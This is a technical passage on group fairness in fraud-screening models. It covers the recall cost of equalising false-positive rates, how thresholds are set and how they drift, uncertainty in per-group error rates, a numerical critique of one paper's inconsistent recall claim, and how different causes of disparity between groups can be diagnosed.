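Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that the best rule with equal FPRs has one threshold per group. They showed that if a rule flags some low-risk people in a group while passing over riskier ones, the decision-maker can do better by flagging the riskier people instead. A smaller share of them are innocent, so the decision-maker can flag more people for the same number of false positives and catch more of the guilty.

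A study of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, compared rules that each detained 30 percent of them. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, a single threshold detained 14 percent of those who were white and 32 percent of those who were black. Equalising those rates raised the estimated amount of violent crime by released defendants by 7 percent. In the fraud example, equalising the false-positive rates raises missed frauds by only 2.6 percent. The Florida rules limited the total number of people detained, whereas a false-positive limit counts only those flagged wrongly. The two kinds of limit are almost the same in fraud screening, because about nine in ten flagged applicants are honest.

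### Partial equality costs much less

*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that each group's best ROC curve is concave, so recall rises more and more slowly as the FPR increases. Near the best rule, moving the first few wrongful refusals from older to younger applicants lowers total recall very little, because the bank loses about as much recall in one group as it gains in the other. Each further move lowers total recall by more than the one before.

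In the example, closing half of the gap in FPRs lowers recall by 0.3 points, and closing the other half lowers it by another 1.0. Reaching an FPR ratio of 0.8, the usual benchmark, lowers recall by 0.8 points in total. A bank could thus get most of the way to equal FPRs with a little over half the recall loss of full equality.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved a general version of this for rules that minimise the total number of errors. They start from a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma with several constraints, each with its own multiplier. The method works whenever a fairness gap is a weighted sum of the decisions, as gaps in FPR, recall and the share flagged are. For each of these, and for equalised odds, the best rule has one probability threshold per group. They also proved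 that, for any single such gap, the number of errors rises convexly as the gap shrinks, so the last steps to equality add the most errors.

They also cover a bank that may use age in training but not when it decides on an application. The best rule then depends on the probability, given the applicant's other details, that the applicant is older. It requires stronger evidence of fraud to flag applications that look like older people's, including those that come from younger people. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) has since extended the theory to data in which each case is a curve instead of a list of values.

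Matching the 55 percent recall of good models on BAF requires a d of about 1.77, and the best rule then has an FPR ratio of 0.45. Normal scores are only an approximation, but this result again suggests that fraud rates alone do not explain the ratios of around 0.3 in the 2022 models.

### When fraud is harder to recognise in one group

In the second example, the two groups are the same size and have the same fraud rate, but d is 2.0 in group A and 1.2 in group B. This could happen if a feature such as a suspicious email address is a strong sign of fraud in one group but a weak one in the other.

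| Rule, at a total FPR of 5% | FPR, A | FPR, B | Recall, A | Recall, B | Total recall | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability threshold | 5.1% | 4.9% | 64% | 32% | 48% | – |
| Equal FPR | 5.0% | 5.0% | 64% | 33% | 48% | under 0.1 |
| Equal precision | 7.7% | 2.3% | 72% | 21% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Equal recall | 1.5% | 8.5% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 5.2 |
| Equalised odds | 5.0% | 5.0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 15.5 |

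Predictive equality, meaning equal false-positive rates across groups, requires almost no sacrifice here, but the bank would stop nearly two thirds of the fraud in group A and only a third in group B. A bank that reported only false-positive rates would not see this gap.

The FPRs are so close only by coincidence. With a total limit of 20 percent, the best rule has an FPR of 15 percent for group A and 25 percent for group B. With a limit of 1 percent, group A has the higher rate, at 1.5 percent compared with 0.5 percent for B. When features are uninformative, most people's estimated risk stays close to their group's average, so few of them reach a high threshold, whether they are honest or not. Poor separability therefore does not always lead to more wrongful refusals. Under a strict limit, the bank may flag few people in the group and miss most of its fraud.

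Equalising recall involves a much larger trade-off. To raise recall in group B from 32 to 43 percent, the bank has to flag many more honest people in that group, and it can stay within the limit only by flagging far fewer people in group A. Honest people in B are then refused almost six times as often as those in A. If A were younger applicants and B older ones, the bank would better protect older people from identity theft, but only by refusing more honest older applicants.

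In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied a problem that, in fraud terms, is to maximise recall subject to a limit on total FPR and a limit on the recall gap between groups. They prove that a solution always exists if scores are continuous, and that it has one cutoff per group. If the bank raises one group's cutoff, it must lower the other's to keep the total FPR constant, but raise the other's to keep the recall gap constant. On a plot of one cutoff against the other, the first condition therefore gives a falling curve and the second a rising one, and the solution is where they cross.

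The score cutoffs that maximise recall under a shared false-positive limit do not depend on how common fraud is overall, provided that each group's share of the fraud and of the legitimate applications stays the same. If fraud doubled in both groups, the best cutoffs would hardly move. Only the groups' relative fraud rates matter, because the limit fixes the share of honest applicants the bank may refuse. A bank that instead refused everyone above a fixed probability of fraud would refuse more people as fraud increased.

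In the paper's numerical example, fraudulent scores average 4 points more than legitimate ones in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The total false-positive rate is limited to 10 percent. When the recall gap between the groups is also limited to 10 points, total recall is 73.8 percent. The paper reports 80.5 percent recall without this fairness constraint, using the same score cutoff in both groups. But by the paper's own formula, the best unconstrained rule uses cutoffs of 2.08 and 2.73 and reaches 81.8 percent. The constraint therefore lowers recall by 8 points, not the 6.7 that the paper's figures imply.

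One test used data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, grouped by sex. The limit applied to the share of defaulters classed as safe, and the fairness method aimed to equalise how often reliable men and women were rejected. With the limit alone, the average model rejected 70.1 percent of reliable customers, with a gap of 5.0 points between men and women. One version of the fairness method halved the gap, and the rejection rate stayed at 70.1 percent. The starting gap was small, so the method only had to make the adjustments that raised rejections least.

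### Equalised odds by making one group's decisions worse

Equalised odds lowers recall by 15.5 points in the second example because no cutoff in group B gives more than 33 percent recall at a 5 percent FPR, and group A has to come down to that level. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) make this easy to see in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. They write each fairness measure in terms of the groups' recalls and FPRs, and choose a target point for each group on or below its ROC curve. Randomising between thresholds reaches the points below the curve.

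To lower group A's recall to 33 percent while keeping its FPR at 5 percent, the bank could first flag the group's most suspicious applications, which would include 30 percent of its frauds and 0.6 percent of its honest applicants. It could then flag 4.5 percent of the group's remaining applications at random. Almost nine in ten of the group's wrongful refusals would come from the random flagging.

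Compared with equal FPRs, this leaves group B unchanged and lets through almost half of the fraud that the bank was stopping in group A, so it seems to benefit no one. Better evidence about group B would help much more. If new features raised group B's d to 1.6, its recall at a 5 percent FPR would be 48 percent, without making anyone in group A worse off.

Approximate equality can reduce a model's performance far less than exact equality. On COMPAS and a dataset of American incomes, Jiang and Dobriban's method came close to demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision at the same time, while losing nearly the least accuracy possible. But accuracy is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare, so a bank would have to measure the loss in recall at its own false-positive limit.

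### Stricter limits make ratios worse

The third example concerns the limit itself. Suppose the bank applies one cutoff to both groups. Scores are normally distributed with unit variance in each group, but legitimate applicants in the second group score 0.5 standard deviations higher on average. Raising the cutoff lowers the false-positive rate in both groups.

| FPR, first group | FPR, second group | FPR ratio | Gap in points |
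|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.6% | 0.55 | 16.6 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 0.40 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.21 | 0.4 |

The applicants and the model stay the same, but with each step to a stricter limit, the model looks less fair by the ratio of the two groups' false-positive rates and fairer by the gap in percentage points. Both readings are correct. A stricter limit prevents many more wrongful refusals in the second group than in the first, but the second group also makes up a growing share of the wrongful refusals that remain.

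The ratio falls because of the shape of the normal distribution. Far out in the tail, at a cutoff t, the share of scores above t is roughly the height of the curve at t divided by t. For two unit-variance curves that are δ apart, the ratio of those shares is then approximately

exp(−δt + δ² ÷ 2) × (t − δ) ÷ t,

which approaches zero as t increases. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) derives the same result for programmes that can select only a small fraction of the population, and finds that relative inequality grows as places become scarcer.

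*A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits* (2021) proves that when normal distributions differ, one always comes to dominate the far tail completely, but that this need not happen with Laplace or Cauchy distributions, which have heavier tails. If the scores above followed Laplace distributions with the same variance and difference in means, the ratio would be 0.49 in every row of the table. A bank therefore can't predict its ratio at a 1 percent limit from its ratio at 5 percent without examining the tails of its own scores.

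The first example follows the same pattern, because a common probability threshold has the same effect as adding 0.44 to every older applicant's score. If the total limit falls from 5 to 1 percent, the FPR ratio under the best rule drops from 0.42 to 0.32. Requiring equal FPRs then lowers recall by 1.1 points, slightly less than at the 5 percent limit, but the relative loss is greater because total recall is only 24.4 percent.

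### Fairness at the limit, not on average

Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a random fraudulent application scores higher than a random legitimate one. Equal AUCs are weak evidence of fairness at a particular limit. If fraudulent scores in the third example were also 0.5 higher in the second group, both groups would have the same AUC, but honest people in the second group would still be 2.5 times as likely to be refused as those in the first when the first group's FPR is 5 percent.

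*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives an example from lending, where a high score means that the applicant is likely to repay. Good borrowers in two groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower, so the model passes a test for equal AUCs. But at a cutoff of 0.85, the lender rejects 30 percent of good borrowers in one group and 60 percent in the other. The two rates are equal only at a cutoff of 0.72, where about a quarter of bad borrowers would get a loan. Equal AUCs guarantee only that the groups' ROC curves cross somewhere, which may be at a false-positive limit the lender would never use.

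During training, their alternative penalises differences between the groups at chosen points on the score distributions. They prove that small differences at closely spaced points guarantee small differences in between, as long as the distributions have no very flat or steep parts. In tests on COMPAS and a census income dataset, they set constraints at FPRs and recalls of one eighth and one quarter. The groups' score distributions then matched almost perfectly from zero to one quarter. AUC fell slightly on COMPAS and more noticeably on the income data.

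A bank screening for fraud would need to set its points at false-positive rates of 5 percent and below. It would also need a tight tolerance, because the guarantee limits the gap between groups in percentage points. A tolerance of 2 percentage points allows rates of 5 and 7 percent, a ratio of 0.71. At a 1 percent limit, the same tolerance would allow rates of 1 and 3 percent, so honest people in one group could be three times as likely to be refused as honest people in the other.

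## Measuring group error rates and checking reported ones

The examples in the previous section assume that the exact score distributions are known. A bank has only a limited number of labelled past applications from which to estimate how a model will treat future applicants. Its estimates can be wrong because the threshold was set on the wrong data, applicants change, or a group contains too few frauds.

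### The procedure

1. Train the model on the earliest months.
2. Score a later validation month and set the threshold there, so that 5 percent of the legitimate applications score above it.
3. Freeze the model and the threshold.
4. Score a still later test month once. In each group, count the legitimate and fraudulent applications, and how many of each the model flags.
5. Report the total false-positive rate (FPR), each group's FPR and recall, the counts behind them, and an interval for each rate.

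In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) split the base BAF dataset in this way, with six months for training, one for validation and one for testing. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the first three months of BAF and set a threshold of 0.051 on the fourth, where recall was 57.9 percent at a 5 percent FPR. They kept that threshold for the later months. Because the 57.9 percent comes from the month used to set the threshold, it is a validation result, and recall in later months could differ.

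The table shows what a bank might report for a test month with 100,000 applications. The group sizes and fraud rates come from the base BAF dataset, and the error rates are close to those of the single probability threshold in the previous section.

| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applications | 76,307 | 22,586 | 98,893 |
| Legitimate applications flagged | 2,912 | 2,033 | 4,945 |
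| FPR (95% interval) | 3.8% (3.7–4.0) | 9.0% (8.6–9.4) | 5.0% (4.9–5.1) |
| Frauds | 693 | 414 | 1,107 |
| Frauds flagged | 298 | 248 | 546 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 43% (39–47) | 60% (55–65) | 49% (46–52) |

Readers can check reported error rates if a paper also gives the counts. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports 1,141 frauds caught, 2,923 missed, 190 false positives and 113,854 true negatives. These counts match its stated recall of 28.1 percent and false-positive rate of 0.167 percent. The target false-positive rate of 0.15 percent would have meant 171 false positives, and the excess of 19 could easily be chance.

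Some models can't hit a target exactly because many applications have the same score. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for software agents that make purchases, many legitimate sessions shared the highest possible risk score. Keeping the share of blocked sessions strictly below 1 percent would have meant blocking none. The researchers let the share go somewhat over 1 percent, and it was 0.9, 1.9 and 1.5 percent in three runs.

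Alves and colleagues point out that the achieved FPR matters when comparing models. In the earlier examples, each extra point of FPR near the 5 percent limit raises recall by about four points. A model with a test FPR of 5.6 percent therefore gains about two points of recall just by exceeding the limit.

Wrong labels also distort the threshold. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes how this happens when frauds in the validation data are labelled as legitimate. The model correctly flags some of them, but they count as false positives, so the bank overestimates the FPR and sets the threshold too high. If a fifth of the frauds in the table were mislabelled this way, the measured FPR would be 5.1 percent instead of 5.0. In the older group it would be 9.2 percent instead of 9.0, because that group has more fraud.

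### Why the threshold should not come from the test data

Some studies use the test labels to set the threshold so that the overall false-positive rate is 5 percent. A bank would not yet have those labels when setting its own threshold.

A threshold set for a 5 percent false-positive rate can produce a much higher rate when it is reused later. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study of recognising ships by their radio signals, set a threshold to give 5 percent false alarms. When the researchers reused it at least ten days later, the false-alarm rate was 20.9 percent. Setting the threshold on the test data instead gave a 5 percent rate and 85.3 percent detection, which they describe as a best case that nobody could deploy. A reader who saw only that result would think the system could stay within its 5 percent limit.

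Jesus and colleagues also set the threshold on their test months, and suggest that later users of BAF set it on separate data. A bank that fixes its threshold in advance could therefore have a different FPR ratio from the 0.3 they found.

Choosing the best of many models on the test data also inflates that model's measured recall. With 1,107 frauds, the standard error of recall is 1.5 points. If 100 equally good models had independent errors, the best would appear almost four points better than it was. Real models misclassify many of the same applications, so the best model's recall is inflated by less than this.

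Pande and Zeng used simulations to measure how often simple fraud rules that meet a minimum precision or recall on validation data miss it on new data. They took ten rules and considered all 385 combinations of up to four, where a combination flags a case if any of its rules applies. They then chose the combination that performed best on the validation data while meeting the minimum. Even without drift, an average of 20.6 percent of the chosen combinations missed the minimum on new data when the validation set had 1,500 rows. The figure fell to 9.9 percent with 15,000 rows and 4.5 percent with 150,000.

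Their remedy was to require the lower end of a confidence interval to meet the minimum, with a correction for having 385 candidate combinations. Every accepted combination then met the target. But with 1,500 validation rows, the method accepted a combination in only 61.3 percent of cases, compared with 97.5 percent without the interval.

A bank can apply the same idea to an FPR limit by requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 5 percent, although this does not protect against drift. For one model fixed in advance, the observed FPR in a validation month with 98,893 legitimate applications would have to be at most 4.9 percent to give 95 percent confidence. With only 982, it would have to be at most 3.8 percent, and the bank would lose several points of recall.

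### Drift in the total and in each group

Scores drift when honest applicants change, fraudsters adapt, or the bank alters its form or marketing. A higher fraud rate does not by itself change the FPR at a fixed threshold, because the FPR depends only on legitimate applications. The FPR also varies by chance, even without drift. With about 99,000 legitimate applications in both the validation and test months, the test FPR should fall between 4.8 and 5.2 percent in 95 percent of cases, so 5.6 percent would be a clear sign of drift.

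The total FPR can change even if neither group's rate does. If older people's share of legitimate applications in the table rose from 23 to 30 percent, the total would rise from 5.0 to 5.4 percent.

A common remedy is to recompute the threshold from recent scores without waiting for labels. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested this on two network datasets, where drift had raised the FPR at a frozen threshold from 5 percent to 6.1 and 7.1 percent. Recomputing the threshold brought both back to 5.0 percent. In the ship study, recomputing the threshold on the first quarter of the later recordings reduced the false-alarm rate from 20.9 to 5.3 percent.

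This method relies on a stable fraud rate. The model in the table flags 5.5 percent of all applications. If the fraud rate doubled and the bank kept flagging 5.5 percent, more of the flagged applications would be fraudulent, so the FPR would fall to about 4.5 percent. Recall would also fall.

A bank that monitors only its total FPR can miss a growing imbalance between groups, because adjusting the threshold restores the total but not the balance. Suppose the scores of honest older applicants rise by 0.2 standard deviations and those of younger applicants stay the same. In the normal model from the previous section, the older group's FPR rises from 9.0 to 12.7 percent, the total rises from 5.0 to 5.8 percent, and the FPR ratio falls from 0.42 to 0.30. If the bank then tightens its threshold until the total is 5 percent again, the FPR becomes 3.2 percent for younger applicants and 11.1 percent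 for older ones. The ratio is then 0.29, slightly worse than before the correction.

Each group's FPR is harder to monitor once the model is in use, because refused applicants never get labels. But since about nine in ten flagged applicants are honest, the share of each group that the model flags is a good substitute for its FPR. In the table, the model flags 4.2 percent of younger applications and 9.9 percent of older ones, which gives the same ratio as the FPRs, 0.42. A sudden change in these shares is a reason to investigate, although it could also come from a change in fraud. To measure the FPR directly, the bank would have to accept a random sample of flagged applicants and wait for their labels.

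BAF includes two variants for testing models under drift. In Variant IV, the fraud rates in the two age groups are 0.3 and 1.7 percent in the first six months and 1.5 percent in both groups afterwards. In Variant V, two added features make fraud easier to recognise in the younger group for the first six months but not afterwards. Jesus and colleagues found that recall was lower on both variants than on the corresponding datasets without these changes, and that the models with the highest recall on the base dataset were not necessarily the best on the drifting ones.

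### How precise the group rates are

If n applications are independent and the model flags a share p of them, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

Here n is the group's number of legitimate applications for FPR and its number of frauds for recall. The 23,000 older applicants in the table include 22,586 who are legitimate and 414 fraudsters, so the standard error is about 0.2 points for an FPR of 9 percent but 2.4 points for a recall of 60 percent. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

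Recall is harder to measure precisely in smaller groups. A sample of 1,000 older applicants would include about 18 frauds, so the standard error would be about 12 points for recall, compared with 0.9 points for the FPR. If the model caught 11 of the 18, the exact 95 percent interval for recall would run from 36 to 83 percent. A bank needs roughly 185 frauds in each group to distinguish a ten-point gap in recall from no gap, which makes finer comparisons difficult, such as between older people on low and high incomes.

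With so few frauds, an exact interval, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval that Pande and Zeng use, is better than adding and subtracting two standard errors. A count of zero also needs an interval. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reports no false positives in 80 legitimate cases as a rate of at most 3.8 percent. This follows from the rule of three, which gives an approximate upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

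Pombal and colleagues showed in an experiment on the bank's real data that fairness measurements can mislead when one group is small. They assigned applicants to two groups at random, so a model had no real group difference to learn. They did this ten times, each time measuring the fairness of the model with the highest recall. The models were fair on average, but when one group had only 1 percent of the applicants, the fairness ratios varied so much that some models looked unfair to one group and some to the other.

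These intervals cover only chance variation in the test data. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change its error rates. In the ship study, the false-alarm rate at the recomputed threshold ranged from 3.0 to 9.2 percent across five seeds. Readers cannot see this variation in a study that reports only one training run.

### Intervals for an FPR ratio

The ratio of two rates has no equally simple standard error, so analysts often use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling:

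1. Draw applications at random from the test month, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Apply the frozen threshold and compute the younger group's FPR divided by the older group's.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratios as the 95 percent interval.

For the counts in the table, the ratio is 0.42 and the interval is about 0.40 to 0.45. With 1,000 older applicants and a younger group reduced in the same proportion, the interval would be about 0.33 to 0.56. To include uncertainty about the threshold, the analyst can also resample the validation month and reset the threshold each time. If applications come in linked batches, such as those from a fraud ring, the analyst should resample whole batches together.

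A ratio of two groups' false-positive rates (FPRs) should keep the same group in the numerator throughout. Many studies instead divide the lower rate by the higher, so the ratio can never exceed 1 and chance differences always make a model look less fair. If two groups each had 982 legitimate applicants and a true FPR of 5 percent, the lower measured rate divided by the higher would average about 0.86 and would fall below the usual benchmark of 0.8 about one time in four.

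A ratio of FPRs is unreliable when a model flags very few people. At an FPR of 0.05 percent in both groups, the model in the table would wrongly flag about 38 younger people and 11 older ones. Chance alone could then put the measured ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 2, even though the true ratio is 1. If the model flagged nobody, the ratio would be zero divided by zero, and a program might return 0, 1 or no value.

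The ratio is also uninformative when a model flags nearly everyone, because no rate can exceed 100 percent. If both groups have an FPR of at least 90 percent, the lower rate divided by the higher must be at least 0.9. A very loose limit therefore pushes the ratio towards 1, the opposite of a strict limit's effect. In the earlier example with scores 0.5 standard deviations apart, the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.72 when the first group's FPR is 50 percent, and to 0.93 when it is 90 percent.

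### A claim of 90.8 percent recall

*Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025) reports 90.8 percent recall on BAF at a 5 percent FPR, with predictive equality above 98 percent, but its tables contradict this result. Other studies of BAF report recall of about 45 to 57 percent at the same FPR, so the result would be a large advance, with almost no difference between groups.

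The model is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Half of its output units represent fraud and half represent legitimate applications, and the half that emits more pulses determines the classification. The researchers tested six configurations on each of the six BAF datasets and reported the results in a 36-row table.

The row with 90.8 percent recall has an FPR of 4.7 percent and a true negative rate of 52.6 percent. The true negative rate is the share of legitimate applications that the model does not flag, so the two rates must add up to 100 percent. A true negative rate of 52.6 percent implies an FPR of 47.4 percent, about ten times the printed figure.

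Eight other rows have the same discrepancy, always by a factor of ten. The table below shows five of the nine rows, followed by two whose rates do add up.

| Output units, time steps and dataset | Recall | Printed FPR | Printed true negative rate | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 20, Variant I (headline) | 90.8% | 4.7% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 200, 20, Variant V | 85.3% | 4.5% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
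| 200, 20, Variant III | 60.1% | 2.5% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 20, 20, Variant I | 87.4% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| 2, 50, Variant V | 91.0% | 5.4% | 45.9% | 54.1% |
| 200, 50, Variant III | 90.0% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| 2, 20, base | 31.9% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 4.5% |

The higher FPR is much more plausible. In the rows where the reported rates are consistent with each other, a recall of about 90 percent comes with an FPR of 44 percent or more. Among those rows, the highest recall at an FPR of at most 5 percent is 33.9 percent, below the results of other studies. On 100,000 applications with a fraud rate of 1.4 percent, an FPR of 47.4 percent would mean refusing about 46,700 honest people, compared with 4,600 at the lower FPR.

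The reported accuracy of 98.6 percent doesn't settle the matter, because it fits neither FPR. Accuracy is

recall × fraud rate + (1 − FPR) × (1 − fraud rate).

A configuration that flagged nobody on the same dataset also has an accuracy of 98.6 percent in the table, so about 1.4 percent of the test data must be fraud. At that fraud rate and a recall of 90.8 percent, accuracy would be 95.2 percent with an FPR of 4.7 percent and 53.1 percent with an FPR of 47.4 percent. An accuracy of 98.6 percent would require an FPR of 1.3 percent. Accuracy is either 98.6 or 98.9 percent in 30 of the 36 rows, even though the FPRs in those rows range from zero to 61 percent. The accuracy column may come from a stage of training when the model flagged almost nobody.

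The headline result is also hard to compare with other results because of the dataset used. Nasif and colleagues attribute it to Variant II in their text, but their table lists it under Variant I, where both age groups have a fraud rate of 1.1 percent. Equal fraud rates remove one of the main causes of unequal FPRs in the base dataset. On the base dataset, the same configuration had a recall of 47.6 percent, a printed FPR of 1.4 percent and an implied FPR of 14.3 percent.

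The claim that predictive equality exceeds 98 percent for every attribute does not hold for the headline configuration, where it is 99.0 percent by age and 98.1 percent by income but 95.9 percent by employment status. The fairness table does not name the dataset or give the group FPRs. If the ratios come from a model that wrongly flags almost half of all honest applicants, they are weak evidence of how it would treat the groups at a 5 percent limit.

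Nasif and colleagues write that the search for good settings took fairness into account. Their printed formula for the reward that guides the search is

recall − FPR + bonus − penalty.

The reward adds 1 if accuracy exceeds 95 percent and subtracts 0.5 if the model finds no fraud in the test set. No term depends on a group's error rates, so the reward can't favour the fairer of two equally accurate models. The penalty suggests that the search used the test data, which would inflate the reported performance.

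The reported reward for the headline configuration is 0.307. Under the formula, a model with 98.6 percent accuracy and 90.8 percent recall would earn the bonus and score above 1.4 with either false-positive rate. No model with accuracy above 95 percent could score as low as 0.307.

Other details suggest careless copying. One table gives the model 228,016 parameters and another gives it 711,352, the same digits as the training time in the headline row, 711.352 minutes. The paper describes the test set as 10 percent of the data, covering two months, but every month in BAF contains at least 9.5 percent of the applications, so two months would contain at least 19 percent.

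The current, third version of the paper still contains these inconsistencies. Nobody can be certain of the model's recall at a 5 percent FPR without its raw predictions. The 90.8 percent figure should not serve as a benchmark, and the paper provides no sound evidence that a model can combine very high recall with near-equal treatment at this limit.

### Checks for a published claim

- Add the FPR to the true negative rate, and recall to the false-negative rate. Each sum should be 1.
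- Recompute accuracy from recall, the FPR and the fraud rate. Be suspicious if it equals the accuracy of a model that flags nobody.
- Find out which data the researchers used to set the threshold and choose the model. If they used the test data, treat the result as a best case.
- Check that the recall, the FPR and the fairness ratio come from the same model, dataset and threshold, and that rival methods faced the same dataset.
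- Look for each group's FPR and recall, with the number of legitimate and fraudulent applications behind them. Work out the standard errors if the study does not give them.
- If the researchers say that training promoted fairness, look for a group error rate in the formula they optimised.

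## Finding the cause of a disparity

Once a bank knows that a gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) is too wide to be due to chance, it needs to find the cause, because a remedy for one cause can fail against another or even widen the gap. Groups can differ in size, in fraud rate, in how easily a model can recognise fraud and in how accurate the labels are. Any of these can also change after training. Several causes usually act together in live data, so researchers have studied them one at a time by adding artificial groups to real applications.

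### Five possible causes

Pombal and colleagues call data biased with respect to a group attribute Z if the joint distribution of the features X and the true outcome Y is different in one group than in the whole population. Bias in this sense can make a model unfair, but does not always do so.

- Unequal fraud rates: P(Y) ≠ P(Y | Z). A count of frauds in each group shows this directly, if the labels are right.
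- Unequal separability: P(X | Y) ≠ P(X | Y, Z). Fraudulent or legitimate applications look different from one group to another, as when a suspicious email address is stronger evidence of fraud in one group. A plot of all applicants together can hide this, so the bank has to compare the groups' ROC curves.
- Wrong labels: P*(Y | X, Z) ≠ P(Y | X, Z), where P* describes the recorded outcomes and P the true ones. This is the hardest cause to see, because the test data usually contain the same mistakes as the training data.
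- Unequal group sizes. A group can be small without differing from the others in any other way.
- Change between training and use. Any of the other differences can appear, disappear or reverse after the training months.

### Artificial groups in real applications

Pombal and colleagues tested these causes in 2022 on the AOF data, the bank's private applications. They added a column that assigned each applicant to group A or B, and in one experiment they also added two artificial features, so they knew exactly how the groups differed. They generated the columns ten times for each condition because a single random draw could be misleading.

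The researchers trained six algorithms on every version: LightGBM, the similar XGBoost, random forests (which average many trees), single decision trees, logistic regression and a neural network. They tried 50 random configurations of each algorithm and trained models both with and without access to the group column. Every model had an overall FPR of 5 percent. For each version, they kept the configuration with the highest recall, because a bank would choose that one, and reported the median and range over the ten versions. XGBoost gave the same results as LightGBM, and single decision trees caught too little fraud to be worth plotting.

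### Group size and fraud rates

The simplest experiment, described in the previous section, randomly assigned 50, 90 or 99 percent of applicants to group A. The models were fair on average, but the ratios varied widely when one group was tiny.

Much of that variation is probably measurement noise. If the two test months hold a quarter of the bank's 500,000 applications, a group making up 1 percent of applicants has about 1,250 people in those months, and an FPR of 5 percent means about 62 wrongful flags. Chance alone would then push the FPR ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.25 in about one draw in 14, so ten draws have about an even chance of including at least one model that looks unfair. A bank can use the same design to test a real gap by assigning its applicants to random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, repeating this many times, and counting how often the random groups produce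 a gap at least as wide.

Pombal and colleagues next gave group A two or four times the fraud rate of group B. Every algorithm then wrongly flagged a larger share of honest applicants in A than in B, and missed a smaller share of the fraud in A. Either hiding the group column from the model or equalising the fraud rates was enough to balance both error rates between the groups.

Hiding the group column probably worked so well because the researchers seem to have drawn each applicant's group from the fraud label alone. Honest applicants in A and B therefore had the same features on average, and a model without that column could not tell them apart. With a real attribute such as age, other details of an application would still reveal it.

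### When hiding the group makes the gap wider

To study separability, Pombal and colleagues kept the groups' sizes and fraud rates equal and added two features that made fraud easier to recognise in group B. The models then flagged more honest applicants and missed more fraud in group A than in group B. Equalising fraud rates could not help, because they were already equal, and hiding the group column widened the gap in FPRs. Random forests, the fairest algorithm in the other experiments, were the least fair and the most variable in this one.

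A simple example shows how hiding the group from the model can backfire. Suppose groups A and B have the same size and fraud rate, and most features combine into a normally distributed score that averages 1.6 standard deviations higher for fraudulent applications than for legitimate ones in both groups. The model also uses a feature for whether the email address matches the applicant's name, which is unrelated to this score. In group B, half of the fraudulent applications have a mismatch, compared with only 2 percent of the legitimate ones. In group A, 40 percent of fraudulent and 40 percent of legitimate applications have one, so a mismatch is no evidence of fraud.

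| Best model at a total FPR of 5% | FPR, A | FPR, B | Recall, A | Recall, B | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the group | 6.2% | 3.8% | 52% | 67% | 60% |
| Does not see the group | 6.7% | 3.3% | 50% | 53% | 52% |

A model with group membership as an input can disregard mismatches in group A. Without that input, it learns only that mismatches are suspicious on average, so it gives higher fraud scores to the 40 percent of honest applicants in group A who have one. Removing the input lowers the FPR ratio from 0.62 to 0.49, and the bank also catches less fraud.

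Logistic regression gives each feature the same weight for everyone, so it cannot learn that a mismatch matters in only one group unless someone adds an interaction term. This may be why its FPR gap was wider in the separability experiment than in the one with unequal fraud rates.

Since poor separability does not always raise a group's FPR, as an earlier example showed, missed fraud is the more dependable sign.

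Studies of other data also suggest that hiding an attribute from a model is an unreliable way to reduce disparities. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) audited LightGBM models on public synthetic transaction data. Removing gender did not reduce the disparities, probably because other features were correlated with it. Feedzai warns in *CRAI Keynote Responsible AI the TRUST Framework* (2025) that eliminating protected attributes makes the problem worse, because the bank can no longer measure it. That objection does not apply to a bank that keeps age in its records for testing and withholds it only from the model.

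Some researchers train the model to remove all information about the group from its internal representation of each case. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested this on five tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-rays. On a standard Dutch dataset, after they had removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, removing group information widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 to 0.71. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, the model flags the same share of each, so its error rates must differ between the groups when outcome rates do. A less strict version aligned the groups separately among positive and negative cases. It reduced the gap to 0.03 and left the area under the curve at 0.89.

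In fraud screening, where flagging equal shares of each group comes close to equalising FPRs, the damage would show mainly in recall.

### False accusations and overlooked fraud

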